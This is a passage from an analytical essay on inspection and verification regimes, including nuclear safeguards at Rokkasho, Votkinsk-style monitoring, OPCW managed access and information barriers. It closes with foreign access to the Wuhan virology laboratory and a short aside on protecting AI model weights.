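Accounting for plutonium is much harder in a large plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that a small German plant at Karlsruhe handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant for 800 tonnes a year, which would yield about eight tonnes of plutonium at the same ratio. A measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 3 kilograms at Karlsruhe and 80 kilograms at Rokkasho. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms,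 so the error at Rokkasho could hide the removal of enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

At Karlsruhe, IAEA inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. They could see how the plant was running by glancing at its paper chart recorders, which the operator would have struggled to falsify consistently. Because they were on site, they also discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so its accounts left out the plutonium in undissolved particles.

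At Rokkasho, inspectors began work while the plant was under construction, because radiation would later close off many of the rooms. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) explains that the IAEA identified a little under 100 vessels that mattered for its checks. Its inspectors witnessed three calibration runs for the most important vessels and at least one for the next group, and relied on the operator's data for the rest. They also traced critical pipes and rechecked random parts of the rooms just before workers sealed them. They couldn't verify every feature, and some pipes would be very hard to reach later. The IAEA stored the most sensitive design documents at the plant, under its own seals and Japan's, so that inspectors could consult them without taking copies away.

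The IAEA and Japan have jointly run the inspectors' laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explains that sending samples elsewhere is impractical because the inspectors need results quickly, there are many samples, and radioactive shipments take work to prepare. If the joint laboratory is unavailable, the plan is to use the plant operator's laboratory. That would keep the analysis going, but the inspectors would depend on equipment belonging to the company they were checking.

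Japan also has its own inspectors living nearby and built a separate centre for them (Japan Atomic Energy Agency [JAEA], 2006). They share cameras, seals and instruments with the IAEA. This saves money, but the IAEA has to be sure that the shared equipment hasn't been altered, because the Japanese government is a party to the agreement the IAEA is verifying.

The main difficulties at Rokkasho concerned design rather than the right to enter. The IAEA received plans early, but it had not yet worked out what it needed, and the operator's contracts made changes difficult. Johnson and Ehinger say that designing the data systems after the plant was almost built was costly and frustrating for everyone. The arrangement also lacks a long record at full scale; APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* describes repeated delays to the plant's opening.

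### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium to 3 to 5 per cent for reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich it to 90 per cent for bombs. Inspectors must be inside the hall to look for the extra pipes this might require, but a trained visitor there might also learn how to build a better centrifuge.

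Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on this problem from 1980 to 1983 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Their Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors would do most of their work outside the halls, weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium that entered and left. A few times a year, they could demand entry to a hall without warning, and the operator had to admit them within two hours.

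The two-hour wait before inspectors entered gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not to remove pipework that would reveal a change in production. Inside, the inspectors followed an agreed route, looked for changes, measured radiation from the pipes and checked seals. They did not see inside the centrifuges. The six countries accepted the same terms, so none of their companies had to reveal more than its competitors.

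Even with access to the halls, inspectors could not detect every violation. An operator might bring in undeclared uranium between visits, enrich it to the normal level and remove it without changing any pipes. Inspectors at a declared plant also could not find a secret one elsewhere. Larger plants have added to the inspectors' work. The project designed its approach for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the standard measure of enrichment capacity, while a typical modern design has about four times that capacity and dozens of separate groups of centrifuges. Inspectors can now supplement their visits with instruments that weigh cylinders and measure enrichment continuously.

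### Monitors under the uranium purchase agreement

In 1993, the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel that Russia would make by diluting 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. The Americans wanted evidence that the fuel came from weapons-grade uranium, and the Russians wanted evidence that the Americans used it only in civilian reactors.

American monitors visited each of four Russian plants up to six times a year, usually for about five days. They also had a permanent office at the enrichment plant in Novouralsk, in the Urals. Russia gained the right to a matching office at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio and could send monitors to American fuel factories.

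The monitors used portable detectors to check that containers held uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, examined seals and records, and watched parts of the processing. At first they could do little to check the blending itself, but from 1999 American instruments at Novouralsk continuously measured the enrichment and flow in the three pipes at the blending point.

To make 4.4 per cent fuel from 90 per cent uranium and a diluting stream at 1.5 per cent, the plant needs (90 − 4.4) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5), or about 29.5 kilograms of the diluting stream for every kilogram of bomb material. If the flows didn't match the measured enrichments, the Americans would know something was wrong.

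But the monitors couldn't watch Russia dismantle its warheads. They could establish that Russia had diluted weapons-grade uranium, but not that any particular kilogram had come from a bomb, or how much remained in storage. Officials often credited the programme with eliminating 20,000 warheads, but the monitors hadn't counted any warheads, and officials had calculated the number by assuming 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead.

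The most damaging dispute of the 1990s was over how to compensate Russia for the natural uranium component of the fuel. Russia held back deliveries for months in 1998 and 1999 until the two sides agreed on this. The commercial deal still gave Russia a continuing financial reason to admit the monitors, and deliveries continued until 2013.

### How typical were these arrangements?

In 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published figures on inspectors from a database of arms control treaties at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Votkinsk fits the usual pattern for bilateral treaties in those figures, in which the parties send their own people. Institutional inspectors are more common in multilateral treaties and may come from a body that the treaty creates or from an existing organisation.

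The groups also use different tools. All ten clauses that ban interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven that ban concealment, are in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. The instruments at Rokkasho fit this pattern, while Votkinsk combined resident staff with many sensors.

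The 99 mechanisms behind these figures aren't 99 independent experiments, since one treaty can contain several, and negotiators often copied earlier agreements.

The centre's short account of Votkinsk, in which thirty Americans spent thirteen years watching every truck for SS-20s, is broadly right but needs some corrections. Thirty was the maximum, and the first team was smaller. The inspectors did monitor the trucks, but the missiles left by rail. Inspections under the INF Treaty lasted thirteen years, but Americans remained at the gate for more than 21 years in all. The SS-20 did carry multiple warheads, as the account mentions, but the inspectors checked the dimensions of missile stages and did not count warheads.

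### What made resident access workable

At Votkinsk, the inspectors needed only a few measurements to determine whether a missile was an SS-20. The host could therefore keep them out of the workshops without making the inspection pointless. The worst dispute began when an instrument could have revealed more than the inspectors needed to know, a problem that engineers later tried to solve with information barriers. The IAEA had a broader question to answer at Rokkasho, so it needed design documents, hundreds of measurements and a laboratory.

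Inspectors also need a place where they can check for the items or material they are monitoring. At Votkinsk, they could watch the exits, because missiles were too large to leave unnoticed and the treaty limited the number of exits. At Novouralsk, they could monitor the blending point, because all the bomb material for that plant's deliveries passed through one set of pipes. Neither checkpoint would have revealed missiles or material that the host sent through another site, so inspectors also needed satellites, records or visits elsewhere.

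Reciprocity made the intrusion easier for rivals to accept. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to check. Both sides finished permanent housing for the other's inspectors in April 1989. The access didn't have to be equally valuable, since the Soviet inspectors were monitoring a plant that no longer made the banned motors. Other hosts had different reasons to cooperate. Japan sent no inspectors to a rival's plant but accepted them at Rokkasho because its treaty obligations required it to, and Russia earned billions of dollars from the uranium deal. At Votkinsk, Russia received no such payment and, after 2001, had no inspectors of its own in Utah. It refused to renew the arrangement at the first opportunity.

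## Can inspectors verify a site without learning its secrets?

Inspectors can check a narrow claim about a secret object while learning very little else about it. Engineers have built devices that do this with plutonium, although no government has yet relied on one to verify a treaty. Whole buildings are harder to check this way, because inspectors have to walk around in them.

In the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk, an early example of this problem, the Americans wanted to measure one missile stage, and the Soviets feared that the image would also reveal the missile's design. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues write in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that any such measurement must satisfy "two seemingly contradictory constraints". It must release no classified information, and the inspectors must still have confidence in the result. These conflict because inspectors normally gain confidence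 by examining the object, the instrument and the raw data, which the host may need to hide.

### Managed access, step by step

Managed access addresses this problem by setting rules for where inspectors go and what they see. The OPCW publishes unusually detailed rules for challenge inspections. The accusing state first draws a perimeter on a map, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it can propose a somewhat larger perimeter close to the original.

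While the two sides negotiate the perimeter, inspectors can work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it, where they may take air, soil and effluent samples and point their instruments at the site. A host that drags out the negotiation therefore delays entry but doesn't stop the inspectors from collecting evidence.

Before the inspectors enter, the host gives them a scale drawing of every structure and says which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan that names the places they want to see, and they should begin with the least intrusive methods. The host can cover equipment and remove papers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which protects a company's unrelated recipes.

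If the host doesn't want inspectors in every building, it can ask them to choose a certain number or percentage to enter. The same method works for rooms inside a sensitive building. Because the host can't predict the choice, it can't prepare only the rooms that the inspectors will see. As with the canister openings at Votkinsk, though, random checks are better at catching a large violation than a small one.

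When a host keeps something closed to inspectors, it has to offer other proof that it isn't hiding a violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A brief look can be enough to rule out a large chemical reactor, but not to show what a computer has been calculating.

### Two rehearsals by Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway tested managed access in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, Britain played the inspecting state, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the inspectors had to hand over phones and watches before entering the secure area. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the host reviewed. The host's staff took the measurements while the inspectors supervised.

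The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared bomb and its containers had moved through the declared process. But some of their seals peeled off the painted walls, and they worried that the covers hiding tools could also hide a container for smuggling material out. The host also had too few escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

Britain hosted a second exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the organisers told the host to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The inspectors received no building plans and couldn't find out how the weapon container was made, so they couldn't identify routes by which material might leave or judge whether someone could defeat their seals. They left unsure how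 the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

Britain and Norway are allies, and neither stood to gain by cheating, so the exercises are weak evidence about how rivals would behave. They are better evidence that secrecy can ruin an inspection even when both sides want it to succeed. The United States and Britain held an exercise in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that it also showed how easily confidence could break down.

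### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to permanently monitor plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes, so that neither could use it in warheads again. International inspectors couldn't look at some of the plutonium because it was still in secret forms and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build weapons.

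The specialists first looked for an instrument that could not extract secrets from the object. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they found none. They decided instead to let an instrument collect secret data and to stop the data from getting out.

Engineers at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, later built a complete device, known as the AVNG. *Testing the AVNG*, from American and Russian laboratories, gives the three statements that it checks:

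- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium weighs more than 2 kilograms.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.

Staff shut the container in a room that blocks radio signals. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes are present, and a sealed computer calculates the ratio between them. A second detector counts neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240. The computer estimates the amount of plutonium-240 from the neutron count, then uses the ratio to estimate the amounts of the other isotopes.

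If the device found 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, for example, there would be 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or about 2.12 kilograms of plutonium in total. The device would show green lights. The inspectors would know that the mass was above 2 kilograms and the ratio below 0.1, but not the exact figures.

The two sides have to fix the thresholds in advance. If inspectors could change the mass threshold after each answer, they could keep halving the range of possible masses. Starting with a range of 0 to 8 kilograms, they could work out the mass to within about 8 grams after ten answers. Other disclosures that look harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them.

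A green light doesn't prove that a container holds a warhead. The host could put 2.12 kilograms of spare plutonium inside and keep the bomb. The Trilateral Initiative accepted this limit because it aimed to put weapons material under monitoring, not to identify warheads. Britain and Norway wanted to follow a warhead through dismantlement, but they didn't solve what they called the "initialisation problem", the difficulty of confirming what entered the process. Serial numbers and documents helped a little, but the host had supplied them.

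### Why each side suspects the equipment

A host that supplied the device could rig it to show green for anything. Inspectors who supplied it could make it store or transmit the secret data. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes how this problem complicated the Trilateral Initiative. If the IAEA provided the equipment, the United States or Russia would examine it using undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then need to make sure that nobody had tampered with it. A state that rejected the equipment might not explain why or return it.

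The three parties agreed they had to design, build and test the equipment together. Joint design means both sides know what each part is for, so they can look for anything that shouldn't be there. Britain and Norway built two prototypes from one design, using standard commercial components. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check.

Inspectors still have to confirm that the actual machine matches the design. Under the British-Norwegian approach, they could ask the host to swap any module before a measurement and then examine the one removed.

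If the host provides several identical machines, inspectors can use one and take others apart to look for alterations. Suppose the host provides ten, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and three to take apart. A host that had altered two would have about a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors used an altered machine and dismantled only honest ones. No other number of altered machines would give it a better chance. It would also have a 53 per cent chance of getting caught. These odds assume that the inspectors would recognise an alteration. If a chip manufacturer had hidden the same flaw in every machine, comparing them would not reveal it.

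Inspectors have the most trouble checking a machine after they have used it, because it may retain traces of the secret. Britain and Norway thought the host could release every module for examination afterwards except the one that processed the data, which is also the one a cheating host would be most likely to alter.

Thron, MacArthur and colleagues suggest further checks in *AVNG Authentication Features*. The device can display fuller data in an open mode when it measures unclassified material, and inspectors can choose the order of measurements at random. *AVNG system demonstration* describes tests of the open and secure modes on several-kilogram plutonium sources at Sarov in June 2009. Software could still give correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode, so inspectors would want to mix known samples, including some that should fail, among the secret objects.

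### What the projects left unfinished

By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to agreeing a model text for the Trilateral Initiative. They had largely settled the initial arrangements at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The project's working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. But new presidents had taken office in both countries, and their governments ended the work in 2002. Shea later wrote that they chose to "call it a success, and walk away".

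According to Mayhew, the parties still hadn't agreed on the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or on when plutonium would count as permanently unusable for weapons. Russian security officials were satisfied with demonstrations of the device that continued until 2010, but the IAEA would have had to authenticate it separately. Acceptance by the host's security service shows that the device protects secrets, but inspectors also need evidence that they can trust its lights.

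Britain and Norway kept working on their information barrier. In 2012, they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, and then had to improve its accuracy. In 2015, they still described it as a research tool. These projects showed that information barriers can work in a laboratory, but nobody has tried one on a real warhead whose owner had a reason to cheat.

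### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

Fears about inspectors' equipment have some basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments for experts, aerial photographs and tips.

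Iraq moved documents and equipment around to hide them. From 1996, UNSCOM inspectors listened to Iraqi security units' radio traffic to find out where they were being taken. This helped the inspection, but some of the same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help a government that wanted to remove him.

The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on Iraq without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to the newspaper, operatives hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications that mostly had nothing to do with banned weapons.

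The UN withdrew its UNSCOM inspectors in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The targets included security organisations that the inspectors had studied. Iraq didn't let inspectors back in until November 2002. The spying made Iraq's accusations of espionage credible, but it doesn't explain every refusal, because Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the beginning for its own reasons.

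The body that replaced UNSCOM put its inspectors on the UN payroll instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. These changes reduced conflicts of loyalty but offered less protection against a device that an intelligence service had hidden without the inspectors' knowledge.

### Reciprocal visits to biological sites

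The United States, Britain and Russia tried much more open access in the same decade. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme. That September, the three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as commercial secrets were protected.

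American and British teams visited Russian sites at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of these plants, near Terre Haute, Indiana, during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs, though it never went into production. Pfizer later made antibiotics there. A suspicious visitor could take the old buildings for a weapons plant kept in reserve, and the company could do little to prove otherwise.

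It is unclear whether the Russian visitors learned anything of commercial value. But Pfizer bore that risk so the American and British governments could see inside Russian laboratories. American drug makers later opposed routine visits under a proposed inspection agreement for the treaty that bans biological weapons, arguing that visitors could learn manufacturing secrets. The US government rejected the agreement in 2001, partly for that reason.

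The three countries never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. By then Russia had opened some civilian sites to visitors but had kept them out of the military sites that worried them most.

Inspectors can learn more from talking to staff than from looking at equipment. During an earlier round of visits, in January 1991, a technician at the Vector institute in Siberia told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox. The institute had no international authorisation to hold the virus, and its managers denied the work. Covering equipment or using an information barrier would not have prevented this disclosure, so hosts often decide which employees inspectors may meet and send an escort to listen.

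### What hosts can afford to reveal

Governments have come to tolerate disclosing some facts about their weapons as well as the locations of their sites. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could check each other's weapons without learning how to build a better warhead. They could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, which the host covered first to hide their exact shape. They could also use neutron detectors to check that an object the host called non-nuclear contained no nuclear material.

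Hosts can also make some secrets less useful to spies after revealing them. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that states might exchange some classified details of a site's physical protection, because the host could change its security arrangements afterward. For example, it could change the guards' routes.

A warhead design or a chemical process is harder to replace, but a visitor rarely learns all of it at once. A state that obtained the full design of a warhead would still need plutonium, factories and skilled workers to build a weapon, while a thief with a copy of a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

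A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. If someone copied it, the developer could not undo the loss by training a new model.

An information barrier could protect the weights if its yes-or-no light were the only way for data to leave. At one answer a second, 2 terabytes would take about 500,000 years to get out. The danger comes from the network cables, storage drives and maintenance ports around the barrier. Harack and colleagues propose running sensitive checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, which would mean inspecting all of those connections too. A half-hour failure of the barrier could expose the whole model, whereas the same failure around a warhead might expose only the measurements of one object.

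## What access did foreign partners get to the Wuhan virology laboratory?

French experts visited the Wuhan laboratory regularly during its construction but learned almost nothing about its work once it was running. American officials, who had helped pay for research at the same institute, never got the laboratory records they asked for. The World Health Organization (WHO) visited for a few hours.

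### The 2004 agreement

The laboratory belongs to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The French call it a "P4" because it has the highest of four levels of biological containment. Alain Mérieux, a French billionaire whose family companies work in medical diagnostics, had supported China's request for a P4 laboratory since the mid-1990s. The SARS epidemic of 2003 gave the project a public health purpose that was hard to dispute.

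French and Chinese ministers signed a declaration of intent in Paris in January 2004, according to Institut Pasteur's *France/China* (2004). A formal agreement followed on 9 October, during President Jacques Chirac's visit to China. The agreement was a small part of the trip, and Xinhua's *China, France sign 20 agreements* (2004) lists it alongside deals on railways, aviation and finance.

The agreement authorised France to transfer the parts and know-how for the laboratory. Laske and Massey quote the safeguards that China accepted in return:

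- China would strengthen its rules on holding, moving, importing and exporting dangerous microbes, drawing on French regulations.
- There would be an inventory of virus strains "and their inspection".
- A joint steering committee would help define the laboratory's research programmes, monitor them, ensure that the results were published and assess the programmes every year.

In a 2006 addendum, China committed to bringing its biosafety standards for the laboratory into line with international ones, with help from two French agencies.

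These were commitments between governments. In January 2021, the French government confirmed in a reply to a member of parliament that the law of treaties required both countries to respect them fully (Assemblée nationale, *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*). But the quoted safeguards are much vaguer than the rules at Votkinsk. They don't specify who would inspect the strains, how often, or what France could do if China refused. The member of parliament had claimed that the agreement also required regular audits of how the laboratory stored its strains, but the government didn't address the audits in its reply.

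France and China set up another institute much faster. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai government and the Institut Pasteur, a private French research foundation, agreed on 30 August 2004 to create the Institut Pasteur of Shanghai, and Chirac attended its opening on 11 October (Institut Pasteur, 2004). The founders planned it as a Chinese national institution that would make its own decisions, and it has since dropped the Pasteur name. Even with this partnership, the French foundation never knew what went on in the Wuhan P4 laboratory after its delivery, a senior figure at Pasteur told Laske and Massey.

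### Objections in Paris

Gérard Araud, who was in charge of strategic affairs at the French foreign ministry until 2003, recalled that his colleagues were convinced China wanted a research programme on biological weapons. He said it was very hard to make sure the laboratory wouldn't contribute to one. Bernard Kouchner, a later foreign minister, supported the project but remembered similar warnings from the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. A senior national security official said most experts had concluded that France wouldn't be able to monitor anything.

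Hervé Raoul, who ran the Lyon laboratory on which the Wuhan one was modelled, took the opposite view. He told Le Monde (2020) that virology always brings fears of germ warfare, and that scientific collaboration is a good way to keep a laboratory from being diverted to other uses. His argument is reasonable, but it works only if the collaborators are inside the laboratory. The French government also had diplomatic reasons to agree. After opposing the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it feared isolation and wanted closer relations with Beijing and Moscow.

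The safeguards then caused delays. French officials had to help rewrite Chinese technical standards, and China grew impatient when it couldn't start building in 2009, as it had hoped. Mérieux, who had become French co-president of the steering committee in 2008, accused the French agencies of incompetence. He threatened to resign and warned of a "serious biological accident" if the laboratory opened badly prepared.

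A senior foreign ministry official largely agreed with Mérieux in early 2010. The committee got a new coordinator, and several civil servants left. Mérieux may have been right about the quality of their work, since the ministry had heard similar complaints from its own diplomats. But one of the officials he criticised told Laske and Massey that those officials were the ones who had raised the dangers. Another civil servant remembered asking what France would do if China didn't comply, and the managers admitted they had nothing to propose.

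### Access during construction

Construction lasted from 2011 to early 2015. Architects from Lyon designed the laboratory, a French company handled the containment system, and a Chinese company did the main building work. According to Le Monde's *Dans la jungle des labos de Wuhan* (2020), China insisted at the last moment on putting its own organisation in charge of the project.

France's best access came through Gabriel Gras, a biosafety expert at its embassy in China from 2012 to 2017. He supervised the laboratory's construction and accreditation, and visited once or twice a month, according to CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster. In the South China Morning Post's *‘0 per cent’ chance*, he said the Chinese authorities had not impeded his work. Chinese contractors had tried several times to use cheaper materials, and he had overruled them. Gras could therefore judge the building in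 detail and get faults corrected. But he had not been back since 2017, so he couldn't judge how staff worked there afterwards.

Chinese scientists, meanwhile, trained inside the French P4 laboratory in Lyon. Six went in 2009 and three more in 2015 and 2016, each for three weeks. They practised working in pressurised suits, and had to pass tests and work under supervision for several more weeks before they could open the freezer that held the viruses. The first group included Shi Zhengli, the Wuhan institute's best-known coronavirus researcher.

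### Certification and the 2017 opening

China's national accreditation service approved the laboratory on 13 January 2017. Raoul told Science&Santé (2017), the magazine of France's national health research institute, Inserm, that the Chinese health ministry had the final say on whether it could operate. Governments normally license laboratories on their own territory, so this was not in itself a breach. But France had not secured a second check, such as joint certification, and officials in Paris believed they had "completely lost control" once China alone certified the laboratory.

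French Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve attended the laboratory's opening on 23 February 2017. The laboratory then operated on a trial basis, without viruses, for about eighteen months. Chinese state media announced in January 2018 that it was operational, but Le Monde dates the start of operations to early 2019.

French involvement didn't stop completely. The foreign ministry sent René Courcol, an infectious disease doctor, to help the laboratory set up its quality procedures. He refused to tell Le Monde which parts of the building he had been able to enter. The French government told parliament in 2021 that a French technical expert had been attached to the institute since 2017 to help the laboratory meet international standards for managing risk and quality. This was a teaching role with no inspection duties.

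Raoul had visited the laboratory several times but had never seen it operating. In 2020, he said no French researchers worked there and that he had no idea how it functioned. He had accepted a seat on the scientific council of the institute's centre for emerging diseases, but as far as he knew, the council had never met.

American diplomats had no access agreement, but after talking to the institute's scientists they reported to Washington in January 2018 that the new laboratory had a serious shortage of trained technicians.

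### What kind of promise were the fifty places?

At the opening, Cazeneuve (2017), in *Discours de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, Premier ministre à la cérémonie d'accréditation*, offered one million euros a year for five years, five million in total. Raoul later described this as "1 million euros for 5 years", which Laske and Massey took to mean one million altogether. The Prime Minister's own text is better evidence, and Le Monde also gives the figure as a million a year.

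The figure of fifty scientists comes from Raoul's 2017 interview and doesn't appear in the written speech. Raoul said that the cooperation "should involve" about fifty French scientists under Inserm's direction. Laske and Massey placed all the posts at the Wuhan laboratory, but Raoul didn't say that all the scientists would work there. He said that the possible projects, on the Nipah and Ebola viruses and drug-resistant tuberculosis, were still under discussion, and that Chinese national policy would determine the laboratory's final programme.

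The budget also suggests that the fifty scientists would not all have held resident posts. A million euros a year is 20,000 euros each, enough for travel and some materials but not a salary. Unless their own institutes paid them to move to China, most would probably have worked mainly in France.

None of the quoted clauses of the 2004 agreement reserves places for French researchers. In June 2016, Inserm and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a memorandum that provided for joint programmes between the Lyon and Wuhan laboratories, but Cazeneuve's description of it includes no number of posts. The fifty places were therefore a French plan that Raoul made public in an interview, and there is no good evidence that China ever promised them.

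China and France had promised to run a steering committee. Cazeneuve said that the committee could discuss the details of the research programme at its next meeting, due in spring 2017. According to Laske and Massey, the committee met in June 2016 and had not met again by 2020. It should have turned the plan for fifty scientists into projects, but the plan never got that far.

The timing is odd because relations seemed good in mid-2016. On 1 July, the Institut Pasteur hosted a symposium in Paris where more than 20 researchers discussed projects, some linked to the Wuhan laboratory. The institute was still signing agreements with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in November 2017, including one for a four-year research group connected to the laboratory but based in Shanghai. French and Chinese scientists could evidently still work together outside the P4.

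### Chinese exclusion or French disengagement

In an article written with his former adviser Miles Yu, Mike Pompeo, US Secretary of State until January 2021, accused China of breaking a promise to let French scientists take part in essential research. Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted the article in *La citation de la semaine par Mike Pompeo*. Some people in Paris agreed. A former adviser to President François Hollande told Laske and Massey that it was "farcical" to act surprised that China might not want the French inside its research teams.

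Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister under Hollande's predecessor, said it was unclear whether China had excluded the French or France had lost interest, and pointed to decisions made during Hollande's presidency. Bachelot belonged to the opposing party, so she had a motive to blame his government, but some of the evidence supports her. Yves Lévy, the head of Inserm, replaced Mérieux as co-president of the committee. He had never favoured the project, although Cazeneuve recalled that Lévy pressed him to attend the opening. Lévy refused to approve new technical support for the laboratory because France couldn't monitor it. Inserm, the health authorities and the national security secretariat also turned down China's repeated requests for virus strains from Lyon.

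By late 2017, France had a new foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, who asked the embassy in Beijing to report on the cooperation. The cooperation seemed to be nonexistent. Someone involved at the time told Le Monde about stormy meetings in Paris with Inserm and the research ministry, at which "nothing moved forward".

The evidence that China kept out the fifty scientists is weak, because nobody has named a French researcher who asked to work in the P4 and was turned away. The evidence that China kept France from supervising the laboratory is stronger, because French officials lost sight of its work despite an agreement that a joint committee would monitor it. The two explanations may also have reinforced each other. France withheld strains and support because it couldn't see what the laboratory was doing, which left the institute with less to gain from letting the French in.

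### Where France lost its leverage

France had the most leverage before 2015, while China still needed the design, the containment equipment and the training. France provided these and left research cooperation for later, so China already had a working laboratory by the time it had to decide whether to admit French scientists to it.

Soon after the 2004 agreement, France delivered four mobile laboratories with the second-highest level of containment. Strain inspections could not be tested in the P4 while it was empty, but France could have first asked for an inventory and an inspection at the mobile laboratories, and made the supply of the P4's containment equipment depend on the result. It could also have split the work into stages and made the last one conditional on a joint inspection during the trial period.

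After 2015, France could withhold only strains, advice and a modest budget, and China could get help from other countries. Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory, for example, sent Ebola and Nipah-type viruses to the Wuhan institute in March 2019.

Harder bargaining could have failed too. China might have built the laboratory without France, with no French expert there to reject the cheap materials. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un premier laboratoire P4 grâce à Mérieux* reported that China was already talking about a second P4 laboratory before the first opened.

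A leading researcher at the institute has said that its bat coronavirus work took place outside the P4, in laboratories with lower containment. Even fifty French scientists in the P4 might therefore have learned little about that work. Access to all of these laboratories became an international issue after COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan in late 2019, because governments wanted to know whether the virus could have come from one of them.

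### The American request for laboratory notebooks

From 2014, the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of this money on to the Wuhan institute. American grant rules give the funder a right to see records of the work it pays for, but the NIH had no contract with the institute itself, so it had to make its requests through EcoHealth.

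The NIH cancelled the grant in April 2020. In July, it reinstated the grant but suspended the money until EcoHealth met several conditions. EcoHealth had to obtain a sample of the virus from the institute and arrange for an outside team to inspect the institute's laboratories and records. EcoHealth, a New York charity, had no power to arrange an inspection of a Chinese state laboratory, and said it couldn't comply.

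In November 2021, the NIH made a narrower request, for the notebooks and original electronic files from the Wuhan experiments it had funded. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered bat virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH said that EcoHealth had reported this result too late, which EcoHealth disputed. EcoHealth forwarded the request to the Wuhan laboratory, but the NIH never received the notebooks or files.

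In August 2022, the NIH ended the institute's part of the grant. In September 2023, the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. The institute had received no NIH money since July 2020, so it lost only the chance of future grants. The department later barred EcoHealth, the American intermediary, for five years, partly over EcoHealth's own reporting and supervision. The sanctions hurt EcoHealth much more than the institute, which held the notebooks.

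The NIH had also waited too long to use its right to the records. It could have asked for sample notebooks every year, when the institute still wanted the next payment and nobody had accused it of anything. By 2021, the payments had stopped, and handing over the files could have caused the institute much more trouble than losing a grant.

### The WHO team's visit in 2021

In May 2020, the WHO's member states asked it to help find the source of the virus but gave it no right to enter a laboratory, so it had to negotiate the terms with China. They agreed on a joint study by 17 international and 17 Chinese experts. Chinese scientists did much of the initial research, and the international experts reviewed it with them.

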